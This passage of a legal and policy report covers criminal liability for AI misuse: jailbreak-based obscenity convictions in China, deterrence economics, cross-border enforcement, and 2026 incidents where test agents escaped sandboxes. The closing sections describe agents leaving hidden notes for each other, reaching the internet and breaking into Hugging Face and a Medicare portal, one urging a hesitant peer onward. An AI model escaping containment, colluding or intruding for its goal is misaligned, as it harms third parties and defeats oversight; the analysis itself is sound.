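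The police examined 12,495 chats from 150 paying users and classified 3,618 as obscene. All but nine of the users had at least one such chat. According to El País' *China abre la vía judicial para castigar a los creadores* (2026), some customers said the app often steered conversations towards explicit sex by itself. The app also ranked the most popular characters and rewarded the users who created them.

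In September 2025 a Shanghai district court found the developer and the operator guilty of making obscene material for profit. It sentenced the developer to four years in prison and the operator to 18 months. The main dispute was over who had made the material, since users typed half of each conversation and the model wrote the rest.

The defence said the developer had only wanted the characters to seem livelier and more human. It also argued that users and the model produced the chats together, and that nobody else could read them. The court replied that the makers had designed the app to keep producing obscene content, and that they had real control over its output, which was highly predictable, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】內地首宗AI陪聊App涉黃案二審未宣判* (2026). An important reason the court convicted them of "making" was that they had broken through the model's limits.

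On 3 December 2026 an appeal court changed the offence to making and disseminating obscene material but kept the sentences the same. Beijing News (2026) learned this from a defendant's family, and a defence lawyer gave Yangtse Evening Post (2026) the same account. Neither newspaper reported why the court added dissemination. The addition is surprising because the lower court had accepted that private chats were not dissemination in the usual sense.

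Chinese officials had disagreed about this from the beginning. The police detained one defendant for making obscene material. Prosecutors approved his arrest for both making and disseminating it, then charged him only with disseminating it, and the first court convicted him only of making it. The appeal judges had adjourned the case in January to consider whether experts should explain the technology. Prosecutors elsewhere may have similar trouble applying offences written for books and films to chatbots.

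A court in Yuyao, in the eastern province of Zhejiang, decided the same question with less doubt. Legal Daily (2026) reported in November that the court had jailed six people who got round a model's safeguards and sold sexual chats and images abroad. The leader had been a senior AI programmer at a large Chinese games company. The service opened in January 2025, and by September the police had arrested all six. Their sentences for making obscene material for profit ranged from three years and one month to three years and ten months, plus fines, and none appealed.

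Customers had paid $24,000 for more than 370,000 still images and 6,000 animated ones. The police tested a random sample of 12,500 still images and found more than 9,000 of them obscene. The defendants argued that customers had chosen the characters and typed the instructions. The court held that the defendants had built the system within which customers acted, and had therefore caused the result.

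The judge told the newspaper that a general model with working filters is not a criminal tool. In her view, the defendants turned it into one by repeatedly attacking its limits until it served mainly to produce obscene material. Her reasoning is close to the treaty test for misuse-of-tools offences, which is whether someone has adapted a program primarily for crime. She also said that, when sentencing, courts should allow for how easily AI inflates the amount of material produced. An artist who finished one picture a day would need about a thousand years to match this group's output.

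Getting round safeguards mattered less in a Japanese case, because the crime was creating a computer virus, however the defendant had learned to do it. A 25-year-old man from Kawasaki with little technical training asked several chatbots for parts of a ransomware program, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and hid what he wanted them for. The police found no sign that he had used the program against anyone. In October 2024 the Tokyo District Court sentenced him to three years in prison, suspended for four years.

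| Case | Offence | Sentence | Why circumvention mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien Chat, Shanghai | Making and disseminating obscene material for profit | 4 years; 18 months | It helped show that the developers had made the material |
| Image service, Yuyao | Making obscene material for profit | From 3 years and 1 month to 3 years and 10 months | It helped show that the developers had made the material |
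| Ransomware, Tokyo | Creating a computer virus | 3 years, suspended | It was how he got the program, but the offence did not require it |

None of these courts convicted anyone for getting round a safeguard alone. The Chinese courts came closest, because circumvention helped them decide who was responsible, but they still needed obscene material to convict. In the United States and most of Europe, sexual chats between an adult and a program are usually legal, so prosecutors there would have no offence to charge, even if the same reasoning showed who was responsible. They could still use that reasoning against a developer who jailbreaks a model and sells it to fraudsters as a finished service. If the developer blamed the customers, a court could ask who built the system and who controlled its output.

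The Brazilian fine for hidden instructions punished a failed attempt, but it was based on a duty that lawyers owe the court. Most people who misuse AI will probably be charged only for the harm that follows, which in the Mexican case would be the break-ins and the theft.

### The US order of June 2026

The US government has also focused on the harm. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing existing criminal laws against people who use AI to break into or damage computers, or who use it during a break-in to commit another crime. It specifically mentions people who use AI agents to unlawfully obtain data that someone then uses for a crime.

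The order creates no new offence, because only Congress can create a federal crime. It lists three existing laws: the CFAA, the wire fraud statute and section 1028, which covers fraud with identity documents. It does not list section 1029, which covers fraud with access credentials. Microsoft relied on that section against Storm-2139, and it fits stolen API keys well. Prosecutors can still use it, since the order also covers "all other applicable Federal criminal laws".

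The section applies only when someone illegally breaks into or damages a computer. A fraudster who jailbreaks a chatbot to write scam letters commits wire fraud if he sends them, but the new priority does not cover his case unless he also breaks into or damages a computer. Nor does it cover someone who removes the safeguards from a downloaded model at home.

A priority can still matter, because prosecutors have more cases than they can handle and must choose among them. But section 4 provides no extra money or staff. It sets no deadline, although other parts of the order give agencies 30 or 60 days to act. It also does not require a report on how many cases prosecutors bring, so it will be hard for outsiders to tell whether the order has led to any additional prosecutions.

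FBI Director Kash Patel has said that people who build models for crime should face scrutiny. That would include a supplier who prepares and advertises a model for hackers, but not ordinary AI companies. Since US law has no general offence of making such tools, prosecutors would need to connect the builder to a customer's crime. Advertisements and messages to customers could help prove that connection.

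### Evidence and suspects in other countries

Police usually need a foreign government's help to get evidence from a company in that country. Under the usual legal assistance treaties, a prosecutor sends a request to an office in their own government, which passes it to its counterpart abroad. Officials there get a court order, serve it on the company and send the records back by the same route. In 2013 a White House review group found that the United States took about ten months on average to answer such requests.

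Evidence of AI misuse may be gone before a foreign prosecutor can obtain it. Microsoft said in its complaint that it stored requests and generated content on its Azure OpenAI Service for up to 30 days. A prosecutor who waited ten months might find only billing records.

The Budapest Convention helps with this problem. A member can ask another to preserve data quickly, and that country must then keep it for at least 60 days to allow time for a formal request. Each member also runs a 24-hour contact point. The United States, Britain and Japan are members, but China, Russia, Iran and Vietnam have not joined.

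Some pairs of countries have faster arrangements. Since October 2022, an agreement has let British police send orders for data to American companies without going through the US government. It covers only offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years. British police could use it for a serious hacking case, but not for a case that rests only on the offence of making hacking tools, which carries a maximum of two years.

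It is harder to move a suspect across borders than to move data. Countries normally extradite people only for conduct that is a crime in both countries, so China would have struggled to get Alien Chat's makers back from a country where their app was legal. Many countries also require a treaty with the country making the request. The United States has none with Iran or Vietnam, and it suspended its agreement with Hong Kong in 2020. Of the four men Microsoft named, only the one in Britain lives in a place that has a working extradition treaty with the United States.

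Many states refuse to extradite their own citizens. A member of the Budapest Convention that refuses for this reason must, if asked, put the case to its own prosecutors. A trial in the suspect's own country may be more realistic than extradition anyway, as with the password thieves in Egypt. The local police need the evidence and some interest in the case, and they are more likely to be interested if there are local victims.

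Suspects who are safe from arrest at home can still be caught abroad. Aleksei Volkov, a Russian, broke into company networks and sold the access to ransomware gangs, much as brokers sell stolen API keys. Investigators followed cryptocurrency payments to him, according to Hoodline (2026), and Italian police arrested him in Rome in January 2024. Italy extradited him, and a court in Indianapolis sentenced him to 81 months in prison. He also agreed to repay his known victims at least $9.2 million, according to the US Department of Justice.

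Other governments can help without making the arrest. The US Department of Justice (2026) credited Dutch and German authorities with helping to convict another Russian, who had used a network of hijacked computers against American businesses. Neither case involved AI, but a prosecutor pursuing someone like the operator behind Operation Snowball would need the same kind of help.

The UN convention could extend cooperation to countries outside the Budapest Convention. The 72 states that signed it in Hanoi in October 2025 included China, Russia, Vietnam and Britain, but not the United States. The convention would require members to help collect electronic evidence for any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years, including crimes unrelated to hacking, which would be useful against fraudsters who rely on AI. Human rights groups fear that governments will also use it to pursue critics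 abroad, although a state may refuse a request if it has good reason to believe the aim is to punish someone for their political opinions.

The UN convention may take years to get the 40 ratifications it needs to take effect. The Budapest Convention needed only five, and getting them took more than two years. Both treaties also let a state refuse to help if it thinks helping would harm its sovereignty or security, so neither is likely to lead a government to hand over a hacker who works for it.

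## Does the threat of punishment deter?

The US order of June 2026 directed prosecutors to give priority to people who use AI to break into computers. Whether that prevents any crime depends on whether the prospect of being caught and punished deters people. Direct evidence about people who circumvent AI safeguards is scarce because courts have convicted so few of them. The best evidence comes from other kinds of cybercrime, especially the sale of attacks that knock websites offline, which police have disrupted often enough for researchers to measure the results.

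### Becker's model

Most economic work on deterrence starts from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Becker treated crime as a choice like any other. A person offends if he expects to gain more from it than from spending his time and money on something else. Criminals may have the same motives as everyone else but stand to gain or lose different amounts from crime.

The simplest version assumes a risk-neutral offender, who cares about the average result and not about how much it might vary. Let b be his gain from the crime, p the chance of punishment, and s what the punishment would cost him. He offends if:

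b > p × s

Suppose a thief expects to make $50,000 from an attack he runs with a stolen API key. Punishment would cost him $1 million, counting prison, lost earnings and damage to his reputation. If his chance of punishment is 0.3%, the expected cost is only $3,000, so he goes ahead. If a legislature doubles the penalty, the expected cost rises to $6,000 and he still goes ahead. If the police instead raise the chance of punishment to 5%, the expected cost is $50,000 and he breaks even.

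A legislature that changed only the penalty would need to make it nearly 17 times as severe to get the same result. If the original $1 million represented a ten-year prison sentence, the new sentence would be about 167 years.

AI affects the other side of the formula, the gain b. This is what the offender has left after subtracting the money he spends on tools and helpers and the value of his own time, so a model that does much of the work increases it. An attack that was not worth the trouble a few years ago may be worth it now, even if the police are just as good at catching people.

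### Certainty and severity

In this formula, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling its severity. But Becker noted that people with judicial experience thought offenders responded more to the chance of conviction than to the sentence. He knew of no prominent theory that explained why.

Later research mostly supports them. In *Deterrence*, a chapter that restates his 2013 review of the evidence, Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment. Two of the five studies of imprisonment he singles out as convincing looked at young people who became old enough for the adult courts, which punish more heavily. In Florida, offending did not fall measurably at 18. In a national survey, young men who became old enough for adult court put their risk of jail for stealing a car 5.2 percentage points higher than before, but there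 was no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes.

Longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect either. California's "three strikes" law did have an effect. People with two serious convictions faced at least 25 years for a third, and police arrested them about 20% less often than similar people with only one. The cost of such long sentences probably far exceeded the benefit. The largest effect was in a randomised trial in which courts threatened people who had not paid their fines with a short but nearly certain stay in jail, and many of them then paid.

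The evidence that police deter crime is stronger. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, robberies rose sharply. In Minneapolis, researchers roughly doubled police patrols at randomly chosen high-crime spots, and calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%.

Nagin's explanation is that someone who is arrested may lose a job, friends and standing before any court has passed sentence. He also points out that punishment depends on arrest, prosecution, conviction and sentencing in turn. Nearly all the evidence concerns arrest, so it does not show that mandatory prison terms deter.

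It is less clear how far these findings apply to cybercrime. They come mainly from studies of street crime, and in Denmark fraud increased much less than robbery after the police disappeared. Nagin thinks officers deter mostly by being visible where someone might commit a crime, and he found little evidence that better investigation after a crime makes arrest much more likely. Police can seldom be visible to hackers beforehand.

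Durlauf and Nagin call the evidence for substantial deterrent effects overwhelming, while Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, call it mixed. Both reviews find much stronger evidence that policing deters crime than that harsher punishment does. Chalfin and McCrary add that crime falls when people can get attractive legal work, which may matter for young hackers with skills that employers want.

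### How often cybercriminals are caught

The Cyber Helpline, a charity for victims, recently estimated that about one in 1,000 hacking and fraud cases in England and Wales leads to a charge, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Justice System Failing Cybercrime Victims, Cyber Helpline Finds*. The charity thinks cybercrime affects more than five million people a year and that only about a third of them tell the police.

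If a third of cases are reported, one charge per 1,000 cases is about three per 1,000 reported cases. That is close to an older UK figure for hacking alone. ITPro's *Less than 1% of computer hacking offences resulted in prosecution in 2019* gives 57 prosecutions from 17,600 reported offences, or 0.3%, the figure used in the example above. With the charity's lower estimate, the thief's expected cost would be $1,000.

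The arrest rate is probably somewhat higher than the charge rate, because police release some suspects without charging them. Official statistics offer little help. The ONS, Britain's statistics office, says its main crime figures don't cover prosecutions or convictions for cybercrime. Prosecutors handled 992 offences under the Computer Misuse Act between April 2020 and March 2025, according to a parliamentary answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament. That is about 200 a year, and one defendant can account for several offences.

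These rates are per crime, so the risk of being caught accumulates for repeat offenders. Someone who commits 100 separate offences, each with a 0.3% chance of being caught, has about a 26% chance of being caught at least once. But he also gains from all 100 offences, so in Becker's model his gains still far outweigh the expected punishment.

Courts could try to make up for rare arrests with very harsh sentences. The Niskanen Center, a US think tank, borrows the phrase "random draconianism" for this practice of severely punishing whoever gets caught, regardless of how dangerous they are. In cybercrime, those caught are likely to be the careless and the young.

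### Police action against attack-for-hire sites

Attack-for-hire sites, known as booters, flood a target with traffic until it stops working. Customers pay as little as $10 to $20 a month, and many are teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. The trade resembles the resale of stolen AI access because in both, a few suppliers let many unskilled customers do something they could not do alone.

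Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters* (2019), measured how police and court action affected this market. They used data from decoy computers that record attacks and the running totals that booters publish to attract customers. They modelled weekly attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for steady growth and school holidays, and found five periods when attacks fell well below the model's predictions, all close in time to a known intervention.

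*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) used similar methods and more data to study a larger campaign. In December 2022 the FBI seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those then operating, and in May 2023 it seized 13 more.

| Intervention | Fall in attacks worldwide | Duration | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking forum closes its booter market, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
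| Sentencing over a booter called vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| Seizure of Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| Sentencing over the Mirai attack network, and other events, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| FBI seizes 15 addresses and arrests three operators, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
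| First wave of seizures, December 2022 | 20–40% | About 6 weeks | Vu and colleagues |
| Second wave of seizures, May 2023 | No clear effect | None measured | Vu and colleagues |

The 2019 study found the drops first and then looked for events that could explain them, so it may have attributed some coincidental drops to the police. Other court sentences in the same years, including one for a British teenager whose booter had reportedly carried out 1.7 million attacks, were followed by no visible drop. Collier and colleagues conclude that publicity about court cases has no consistent effect. Attacks often fall around Christmas anyway, so Vu and colleagues treat the estimate for December 2022 as an upper limit.

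When attacks fall after a site is seized, customers may have stopped because they feared punishment, which would be deterrence, or because the site they used was gone.

A British advertising campaign is a better test of persuasion, because it took no booters offline. From late December 2017 to June 2018 the National Crime Agency (NCA), which leads the UK's work against serious crime, paid for Google adverts that appeared when young people in Britain searched for booters. The adverts warned that the attacks booters sell are illegal. Attacks on British targets rose throughout 2017 but stopped rising during the campaign, while attacks on American targets rose faster than before. The researchers could compare the two countries because most booter customers are thought to attack people in their own country.

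The adverts cost only a few thousand pounds. British attacks began to rise again about two months after the campaign ended, and similar adverts in other European countries had mixed results. The campaign also began within days of a British court sentencing a 19-year-old over vDOS, so the adverts may not have caused all of the effect.

Collier and colleagues doubt that the adverts worked by making customers recalculate their risks, as Becker's model would suggest. People in the booter community told each other that the attacks were harmless and effectively legal, and the adverts contradicted this before newcomers believed it. By 2023, after years of police action, Vu and colleagues found that hardly anyone on the main forum still claimed that booters were legal.

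### Where the offenders went

Booter operators recovered quickly from seizures. After the FBI's seizures in 2018, one booter had a new address among the million most visited websites within three days, according to *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019). Its operator had registered the address six months earlier and kept it in reserve. After the first wave of seizures in December 2022, 25 of the 48 seized booters came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 booters seized in the second wave came back.

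Customers were slower to return. The revived sites attracted 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones, even though most had nearly the same name. Yet the number of attacks returned to normal after about six weeks, so customers must have found other suppliers or other methods. About a quarter of visitors to seized sites tried more than one of them, which suggests many already knew where else to go.

Some operators did leave. Of the 23 booters that never returned, two had operators who openly gave up, and one operator later advertised for freelance programming work. Collier and colleagues saw a more lasting change in 2018, when the FBI closed two of the three largest booters. The third was left with about 60% of the market, which made it an attractive target for the next operation. In 2022, however, the two largest booters survived, and many small new ones filled the gap.

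A payment method may be harder to replace than a web address. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of the vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. Many teenagers can use PayPal but don't know how to buy cryptocurrency.

The NCA also set up fake booters to attract customers who were looking for new suppliers. The sites let visitors register, then warned them that they had broken or were about to break the law. The sites received about 7,000 visits in two months, but most of the interest lasted only a week. The agency hoped that customers would come to suspect every new booter of being a police trap, and some forum members did warn each other about such traps.

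### Ransomware groups

Ransomware gangs earn far more than booters and are harder to deter. LockBit, once the most active of them, rents its software to affiliates, who carry out the attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gathers figures for its income before and after police in several countries disrupted it in February 2024. From 2020 to May 2023, about 1,700 attacks in the United States brought in $91 million, an average of $53,000 each. The average payout was about $30,000 in 2024 and about $5,000 in 2025.

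The fall lasted much longer than any effect on booters, but the figures describe only one gang and come from different sources, which may not count the same things. Ransomware may be easier to damage because affiliates must trust the gang to pay them, and victims must trust it to restore their files. According to *Inside LockBit* (2025), a study of LockBit's leaked database, the gang split each ransom 20 to 80 almost immediately. The larger share presumably went to the affiliates, who could take their skills to a competitor.

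The totals for all gangs are less encouraging. *Showing the Receipts* (2024) reports ransom payments of $220 million in 2019, $567 million in 2022 and more than $1 billion in 2023. Payments fell from 2021 to 2022, probably partly because of police action and partly because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. If police action did reduce payments, the effect lasted about a year.

The LockBit database also suggests that these criminals respond to some threats. The gang avoided Russian victims, perhaps out of loyalty, but a gang whose members live in or near Russia also has good reason not to provoke the one police force that could easily arrest them.

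### Who can be deterred

Hobbyists are the easiest to deter because they have a lot to lose and seldom hide. Only about 2% of visits to seized booters came through a public proxy, which disguises the visitor's location, and none came through the anonymity network Tor. A warning at the right moment may be enough for them and harms them less than prosecution. But a campaign against jailbreaks could not copy the British adverts word for word, because jailbreaking from one's own account is probably not a crime in most cases. It would have to warn about clearly illegal acts, such as using stolen access or attacking somebody's computer.

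Legal threats already deter security researchers from legitimate work, so harsher general laws against circumvention would probably deter researchers more than criminals.

Customers of resellers such as Storm-2139 resemble booter customers, so seizures, warnings, pressure on payment companies, and fake shops run by the police may work on them too. The effects would probably last weeks or months, so the police would have to repeat these measures. The resellers themselves are more committed. They lose some customers after a seizure, but arrest is the main thing that could deter them, and it is realistic only in countries that cooperate.

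For professional criminals in countries that will not extradite them, the probability of punishment is close to zero, so a longer sentence under American law hardly affects them. Police can still make their crimes less profitable by seizing their servers or exposing their affiliates.

Punishment can provoke ideological attackers instead of deterring them. After Dutch police helped shut down Webstresser, attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146% while those on most other countries fell. Researchers think the rise was revenge. A foreign indictment mostly restricts where state hackers can travel.

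Companies should be easier to deter than most criminals because courts can easily reach them. But the threat of punishment stops working when a company could cause much more harm than it could pay for.

### Why later punishment fails for the largest harms

The legal economist Steven Shavell described this limit in a 1986 article, *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Someone is judgment-proof if he cannot pay for the harm he causes. A person with $10,000 has no more to lose from a $10 million judgment than from a $10,000 one, so the law gives him too little reason to be careful.

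Suppose that an AI company worth $100 million could save $5 million by skipping a safety test. Without the test, there is a 1% chance that its system causes a disaster costing $10 billion. If that happens, there is a 50% chance that a court will hold the company responsible.

If the company could pay in full, skipping the test would cost it 0.01 × 0.5 × $10 billion = $50 million on average, so it would run the test. But it can lose at most the $100 million it has, so its expected cost is 0.01 × 0.5 × $100 million = $500,000, and skipping the test looks profitable. That decision causes everybody else an expected loss of $100 million.

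Prison helps, because managers can go to prison even if the company is bankrupt. But a manager already facing life imprisonment can't get a longer sentence if the disaster is a hundred times worse. Governments can also require companies to hold a minimum amount of money or buy insurance. An insurer would want to see the test done, although few would promise to pay $10 billion.

A second problem is that the people responsible may not expect any harm. If the managers think, perhaps sincerely, that the chance of disaster is one in 10,000 instead of one in 100, their expected cost falls from $500,000 to $5,000. The developers who most underestimate the danger are the most likely to take a dangerous step, and a punishment that depends on a disaster deters them least.

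Finally, a disaster may leave nobody able to punish the offender. Courts need judges, police, records and a functioning state. An attack that disabled a country's power grid and communications for months would make a trial difficult, and one that killed most of the population would make it impossible. The 50% chance in the example would then be zero. The offender might also die in the attack and so could not be punished.

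### Punishing dangerous conduct before it causes harm

The alternative is to punish the risky act itself, whether or not anything goes wrong. Drunk drivers lose their licences even if they get home safely. The misuse-of-tools offences apply the same idea to hacking, as do bills that would make it a crime to build certain AI systems.

In the example, suppose the law requires the safety test and inspectors catch one in four companies that skip it. A fine of $24 million would then have an expected cost of $6 million, more than the $5 million the company would save by skipping the test. The company, which is worth $100 million, could afford the fine. The managers' opinion about the danger would no longer matter, because the company would be fined for skipping the test whether or not a disaster followed. Courts could also impose the fine before a disaster that might destroy them.

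Punishing people for skipping tests works because they do it far more often than they cause disasters, which gives the authorities many more chances to catch them. The penalty can therefore be much smaller than the harm from a disaster. Governments can also find out early whether the rule is working, whereas with a rule that applies only after a catastrophe, they find out only once it has failed to prevent one.

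The drawback is that the state punishes people who would have hurt nobody. In the example, 99 out of 100 companies that skip the test would never cause a disaster. Fining them may be acceptable, because they saved money by exposing others to danger. Sending someone to prison for ten years because of a 1% risk is much harder to defend.

Mistakes about who is dangerous add to this harm. Suppose 10,000 people alter open-weight models, 100 of them for crime, and police can use a method that identifies 90% of the criminals and wrongly flags only 2% of the others. They would correctly identify 90 people and wrongly suspect 198. More than two thirds of the suspects would be innocent, even though the method is unusually accurate.

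Wrongful punishment also weakens deterrence. If innocent people face a chance e of being punished anyway, a person who obeys the law avoids only the difference between the two risks, so he offends if:

b > (p − e) × s

The thief from the first example breaks even when p is 5%. If people who do nothing wrong face a 2% chance of the same punishment, the extra cost of committing the crime falls from $50,000 to $30,000, so he steals. Punishing innocent people is unfair to them and also gives everybody less reason to obey the law. Becker later said in a lecture that the state should consider how likely it is to punish innocent people.

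Honest people may also avoid lawful activities for fear of punishment. A vague offence of "making dangerous AI" could lead a hospital to abandon a useful model because its lawyers cannot tell whether the offence covers it. These lost benefits are hard to measure because nobody records projects that never began.

Punishing conduct early is therefore easiest to justify when the possible harm is enormous, the forbidden act is specific, and few people have a good reason to do it. Requiring proof of intent or recklessness would spare people who made an honest mistake, though it would also spare some who sincerely believed a dangerous system was safe. Small penalties for a first violation, such as a fine or an order to stop, would limit the damage when the authorities are wrong.

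The threat of punishment deters people only if they might get caught. If a large company skips a required test, an inspector can question employees, read contracts and notice missing paperwork. A person who alters a model on a home computer may leave no evidence, so creating a new offence with a long sentence would give him almost no reason to stop.

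## When a developer's own AI system breaks into other computers

Courts can reach companies more easily than they can reach most hackers, but computer-crime law assumes that a person decided to break in. In 2026, several developers' AI systems broke into other organisations' computers without anyone at those developers telling them to.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In one of its tests, ExploitGym, a model has to find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and ran the models in sandboxes that should have kept them off the internet.

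The agents had begun to get round those limits in May, during training. OpenAI reported that the agents left notes for one another on an internal service that supplied software, then used the same service to reach the internet. A team at the company saw signs of both in late May. After a security alert on 27 June, staff traced unusual activity to an ExploitGym test, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents overloaded the internal service. Staff took it offline, cancelled the agents' access and blocked some of the flaws. The tests resumed on 7 July.

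By the next day agents were back on the internet, looking for answers to the test. On 10 July one of them found login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used what they had found to break into Hugging Face, where they ran commands on dozens of servers and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but weighed this against the goal of finding a solution. According to OpenAI, many agents already had the correct answers and kept going because they wrongly believed the test would also check how they had got them.

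Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own network on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and told the public on 21 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login details and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

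OpenAI also let in outside investigators from METR, which studies what AI models can do on their own, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had used the improvised message board. But three people spent a total of six days on the premises, and they concentrated on 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined. As a result, the public knows about the warnings in May and June mainly from OpenAI, and those warnings matter most for deciding whether anyone was reckless.

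### Anthropic, Meta, Google and Medicare

Anthropic reviewed its own records after OpenAI's announcement and found that its models had broken into three organisations during hacking tests. According to Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, an analysis for the law firm Ballard Spahr, Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left some of them connected. Two of the three organisations had not noticed. Meta said that a similar mistake had let one of its models hack another company, and Google made a comparable disclosure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?*

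In the Australian case, an internal OpenAI agent running without the usual safeguards broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, on 19 June. The agent was researching medical spending at the time, not taking part in a hacking test. It retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had read patients' records. OpenAI had documented the intrusion internally by 12 August but did not tell the responsible government agency until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for tips from the public, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

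### Who entered the computer, and who meant to

If an OpenAI employee had done what the agents did at Hugging Face, a prosecutor would have a strong case under the CFAA. An AI agent is not a legal person, so nobody can charge it. The prosecutor would have to show that OpenAI or one of its employees intentionally accessed Hugging Face's computers.

The first part may be the easier one. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit set aside Amazon's order against Perplexity. According to the law firm Cooley, the court held that Perplexity's customer had probably accessed Amazon's computers, using the AI assistant as a tool. By the same logic, OpenAI accessed Hugging Face using its agents as tools. But Perplexity's customer wanted the assistant to log in to Amazon, whereas OpenAI's staff had tried to keep the agents off the internet.

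The developer's mental state is much harder to prove, because most offences in the CFAA require the defendant to act intentionally or knowingly. Section 1030(a)(5)(B) seems more promising because it punishes recklessness. Cohen and colleagues argue that a company could violate this section by disabling safeguards on a very capable model, telling it to exploit software and giving it restricted internet access.

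Those facts could well show recklessness, but recklessness is enough only for the damage. The defendant must also have intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and that access must have caused the damage. Under this theory, OpenAI could therefore be guilty of harm it did not intend, but only if it intended the intrusion. The theory doesn't explain how careless testing becomes an intentional intrusion.

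The two cases that Cohen and colleagues cite don't fill this gap either. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and crashed many of them. He had not meant to crash anything, but a federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had meant the program to enter computers he had no permission to use. In the other case, a court in 2021 allowed car owners to proceed with a claim against Porsche over a remote software update that they said had damaged their vehicles. Porsche may not have intended the damage, but it intended to send the update to those cars, whereas nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended to send anything to Hugging Face.

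Whether the agents caused damage could also be disputed. The CFAA defines damage as impairing the integrity or availability of data or systems, so a prosecutor would probably need to show that the agents had altered something, not only copied files.

Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, doubts that the companies meant to break into anything. He told the Associated Press that even if an agent acts intentionally, its intent would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies". Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, was more open to a case against a company that had tested its agents recklessly. He thought the Justice Department would have to decide whether to make an example of it. The two views are compatible, since prosecutors often investigate before they know whether they can prove every element of a crime. But Raj has the better argument on the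 text of the CFAA.

A prosecutor might instead argue wilful blindness, a rule that lets courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Under the standard the Supreme Court set in 2011, the defendant must believe that a fact is very likely true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Recklessness is not enough. OpenAI's staff investigated the alert in June, and even if they misjudged what they found, that mistake would not amount to wilful blindness.

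Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) reaches a similar view of cases in which an agent does something its developer neither expected nor authorised, but adds that disabled safeguards or ignored warnings could change the analysis. The law firm published it on 30 July, four weeks before OpenAI disclosed the alert of 27 June and the decision to let the test continue. Those facts strengthen the case against OpenAI, but they show that staff knew the agents were misbehaving inside OpenAI's network, not that staff intended them to enter someone else's.

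Each incident makes the next one harder to excuse. California alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, another agent escaped during training and contacted an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state says OpenAI detected this within minutes but let the run continue for two hours before stepping in. If a company keeps running agents it knows are attacking outsiders, a jury might find that it intended the access.

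### How US law attributes crimes to companies

A company cannot form an intention, so US federal courts attribute to it the intentions of the people who work for it. The company is guilty if an employee or other representative commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. The Supreme Court approved this rule in 1909, in a case about a railway whose managers had paid illegal rebates to a sugar company. A company can be guilty even if it had forbidden the crime. In 1972 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Hilton Hotels for the conduct of a purchasing agent who, against his superiors' instructions, had threatened to stop buying from a supplier unless it paid into a local fund.

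This rule is very broad, but it applies only if someone has committed a crime. In law, an agent is a person or organisation that acts on another's behalf. An AI agent has no legal personality, so it cannot commit a crime for which its developer would be liable.

Prosecutors can sometimes combine what several employees knew to show what a company knew. In 1987 an appeals court upheld the Bank of New England's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals, and approved a jury instruction that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew. At OpenAI, one team had seen agents reach the internet in May, and other staff had linked the agents to unusual activity in June. The leaders who handled the July outage did not understand the significance of the message board, but the employees' combined knowledge might show that the company knew its agents could escape. However, courts have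 been reluctant to piece together a company's intent in this way, and knowing that an agent might escape does not show that the company wanted it to break into Hugging Face.

A court could also extend the rule by treating an AI agent like an employee. The agent's written reasoning might then be damaging evidence against its developer. But such reasoning doesn't reliably show whether a model has anything the law would recognise as intent, and the agents did not all reason alike. OpenAI describes one that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system until another told it to go ahead. A court would have to decide which of them represented the company. Extending the rule this way would also make a careful developer as guilty as a careless one whenever an agent committed a crime in pursuit of its task.

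A better solution may be to punish the company for failing to take precautions. A prosecutor would then not need to prove that anyone there intended a break-in. Australian officials have suggested an offence for a developer whose model behaves harmfully and who "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Britain has used the same approach to bribery since 2011, and a company there can be guilty when someone working for it pays a bribe, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Deciding which steps are reasonable for AI companies would be difficult, because developers have little agreed practice for containing agents of this kind.

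### Civil claims

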